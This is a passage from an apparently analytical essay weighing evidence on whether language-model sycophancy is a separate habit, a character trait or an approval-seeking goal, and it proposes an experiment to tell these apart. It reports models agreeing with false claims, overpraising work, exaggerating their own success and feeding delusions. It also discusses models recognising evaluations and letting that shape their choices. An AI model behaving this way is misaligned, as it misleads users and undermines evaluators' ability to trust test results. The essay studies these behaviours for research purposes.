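The accuracy prompt made all eight models less sycophantic, but it also made them reply coldly more often. About half of the new cold replies were severe failures. The balanced prompt avoided most of this increase in the four models the researchers tried it on, but they had tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Both prompts changed the models' instructions, not their training. The results suggest that much of the sycophancy is a default that a model can drop when told to. A model with a strong drive to please the user should have resisted the instruction more, though one with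 a drive to please whoever wrote the system prompt would also have complied.

Training can also overcorrect by making a model too stubborn. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on a test that counts only abandoned correct answers, but it would also keep its wrong answers when users correctly challenged them. *Room to Reconsider* cites a finding that steering a model away from sycophancy also made it agree less with correct users.

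Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found this trade-off in recent commercial models. They suggested answers to exam questions to each model. In half the cases, the model had got the question wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was less sycophantic but passed up more useful corrections. Some of this difference may reflect how firmly each model held its first answer, which is the problem with flip rates that Yao and colleagues identified. But within a single model, prompts that discouraged sycophancy also reduced the influence of trustworthy sources.

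Pulipaka and colleagues saw no such stubbornness. Across their 16 runs, the judge never faulted a model for refusing to change its position after the user supplied good evidence. Their simulated users presented facts and documents, whereas Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave only a claim about what an expert or textbook had said. Opus 5 may therefore be wary of unsupported claims but still open to real evidence.

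Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that when models agree with a mistaken user, this mostly comes from a failure in how they take in new information and has little to do with seeking approval. To test this, they told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief swayed the models about equally in both cases, which counts against the idea that they were trying to please the user. However, the models were also told in both cases that their score depended only on being correct, which may have removed any reason to please the user even when the user would see the answer.

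### The forecast of one symptom after another

In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares expected companies to reduce the visible problem and then have to keep fixing new problems as they appeared. The first part of this prediction has come true, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large improvements.

GPT-5 reduced everyday flattery in August 2025. Two months later, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that responses that fell short of what the company wanted dropped by 65 to 80%. In 2026, researchers were still finding models that gave unearned praise on moral questions or gave in under sustained pressure.

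But most of these problems existed before the patches. Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves collected reports of chatbots feeding delusions before GPT-5 came out, and Sharma and colleagues had found slanted praise in 2023. Companies seem to have been dealing with old problems one at a time. The incentive explanation predicts the same record if each patch changed the reward for only some kinds of answer. The coldness is newer, but a drive for approval wouldn't produce it, and it looks more like an overcorrection.

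In these cases, OpenAI got something fairly close to what it had trained for, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares trace the problem to a general principle that "you don't get what you train for". The model became more flattering after OpenAI gave users' approval more weight, and GPT-5 became less so after OpenAI rewarded low sycophancy scores. OpenAI didn't want the first result, but it is roughly what rewarding approval should produce. GPT-5 could still have an unintended drive, but these results give little reason to suppose that it does.

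They also expected the game to last only until AIs were clever enough to fake good behaviour under test. Recent models do seem to notice tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and judged that in 43% of the transcripts it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. The audit covered behaviour in general, so it doesn't show that models hide sycophancy from testers, but it makes laboratory scores harder to trust. Measurements on real traffic, like OpenAI's for GPT-5, are less exposed to this problem.

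### Correcting one form and measuring the others

The most direct way to test the forecast is to correct one form of sycophancy and see whether the other forms change. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad came close to this with two small open models. They identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to giving in to users on factual questions, and set them to zero. The table shows how often each model gave the sycophantic response before and after.

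| Behaviour | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a wrong suggestion or a doubt | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Giving in to an objection after answering | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
| Overly positive feedback on work | 49.4% | 49.9% | 42.2% | 47.9% |
| Validating the user in open-ended questions | 93.7% | 92.7% | 96.3% | 94.7% |
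| Reversing a moral judgement under pressure | 33% | 28% | 54% | 52% |

Factual sycophancy fell sharply, while feedback and validation hardly changed. Qwen's feedback became 5.7 points more positive, but this is probably noise, because removing 1,000 random weights of similar size raised it by 3.7 points and the test of feedback on arguments seems to have used as few as 22 examples. The results suggest that giving in on facts and flattering people's work are separate behaviours.

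*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested whether changing sycophancy also changes a less closely related behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers strengthened a sycophancy-related feature in a model's internal activity during fine-tuning, then removed the boost. The model ended up less sycophantic, presumably because the boost already supplied some of the tendency and training therefore built less of it into the weights. Weakening the feature during training made the model more sycophantic. But refusal did not consistently change with sycophancy in either case, as it should have if one general wish to accommodate people influenced both behaviours.

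Neither experiment can settle the question. Deleting weights gives a model no chance to learn a new way of pleasing people, and the refusal test didn't measure other kinds of flattery. Williams and colleagues saw a new tactic appear when they filtered out harmful conversations, but users' ratings still rewarded the new tactic.

A better experiment would start with two copies of one open model. Researchers would train the first to stop agreeing with false factual claims, including examples in which the user is right so that it doesn't learn to reject every claim. They would train the second on the same questions without any user opinions. The training should not reward either copy for approval, because that would encourage the remaining kinds of flattery whether or not the model had a goal. The researchers would then compare how often each copy overpraised poor work, took the user's side in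 quarrels and exaggerated its own success, in both short and long conversations. Vennemeyer and colleagues' datasets, which vary praise and agreement separately, could supply some of the material.

If the different kinds of sycophancy are separate habits, the first copy should agree with fewer false claims but otherwise behave like the second. If training selects a character, the first copy should show less flattery of every kind, since people who readily correct others tend to flatter less. If a goal of winning approval survived the correction, other kinds of flattery should become more common, to make up for the approval lost by disagreeing. More compliments alone wouldn't show this, because polite people also soften bad news with praise. An increase in false reports of success as well would be harder to explain as politeness.

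If every kind of flattery fell, the result would be ambiguous, because the correction might have weakened a single goal instead of changing the character. The researchers could then train both copies further on ordinary conversations in which users make no mistakes, so that nothing in the training rewards agreeing with a falsehood. If the first copy quickly began agreeing with falsehoods again, the correction had probably suppressed the tendency without removing it. But further training of any kind can erode what a model learned earlier, so the researchers could correct a third copy in the same way and then train it only on computer code, to see how much of the relapse was ordinary forgetting.

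The researchers should decide in advance how large an increase in the other kinds of flattery would count. If no increase reached that size in several different models, the whack-a-mole forecast would have been wrong about sycophancy, at least for models like those tested.
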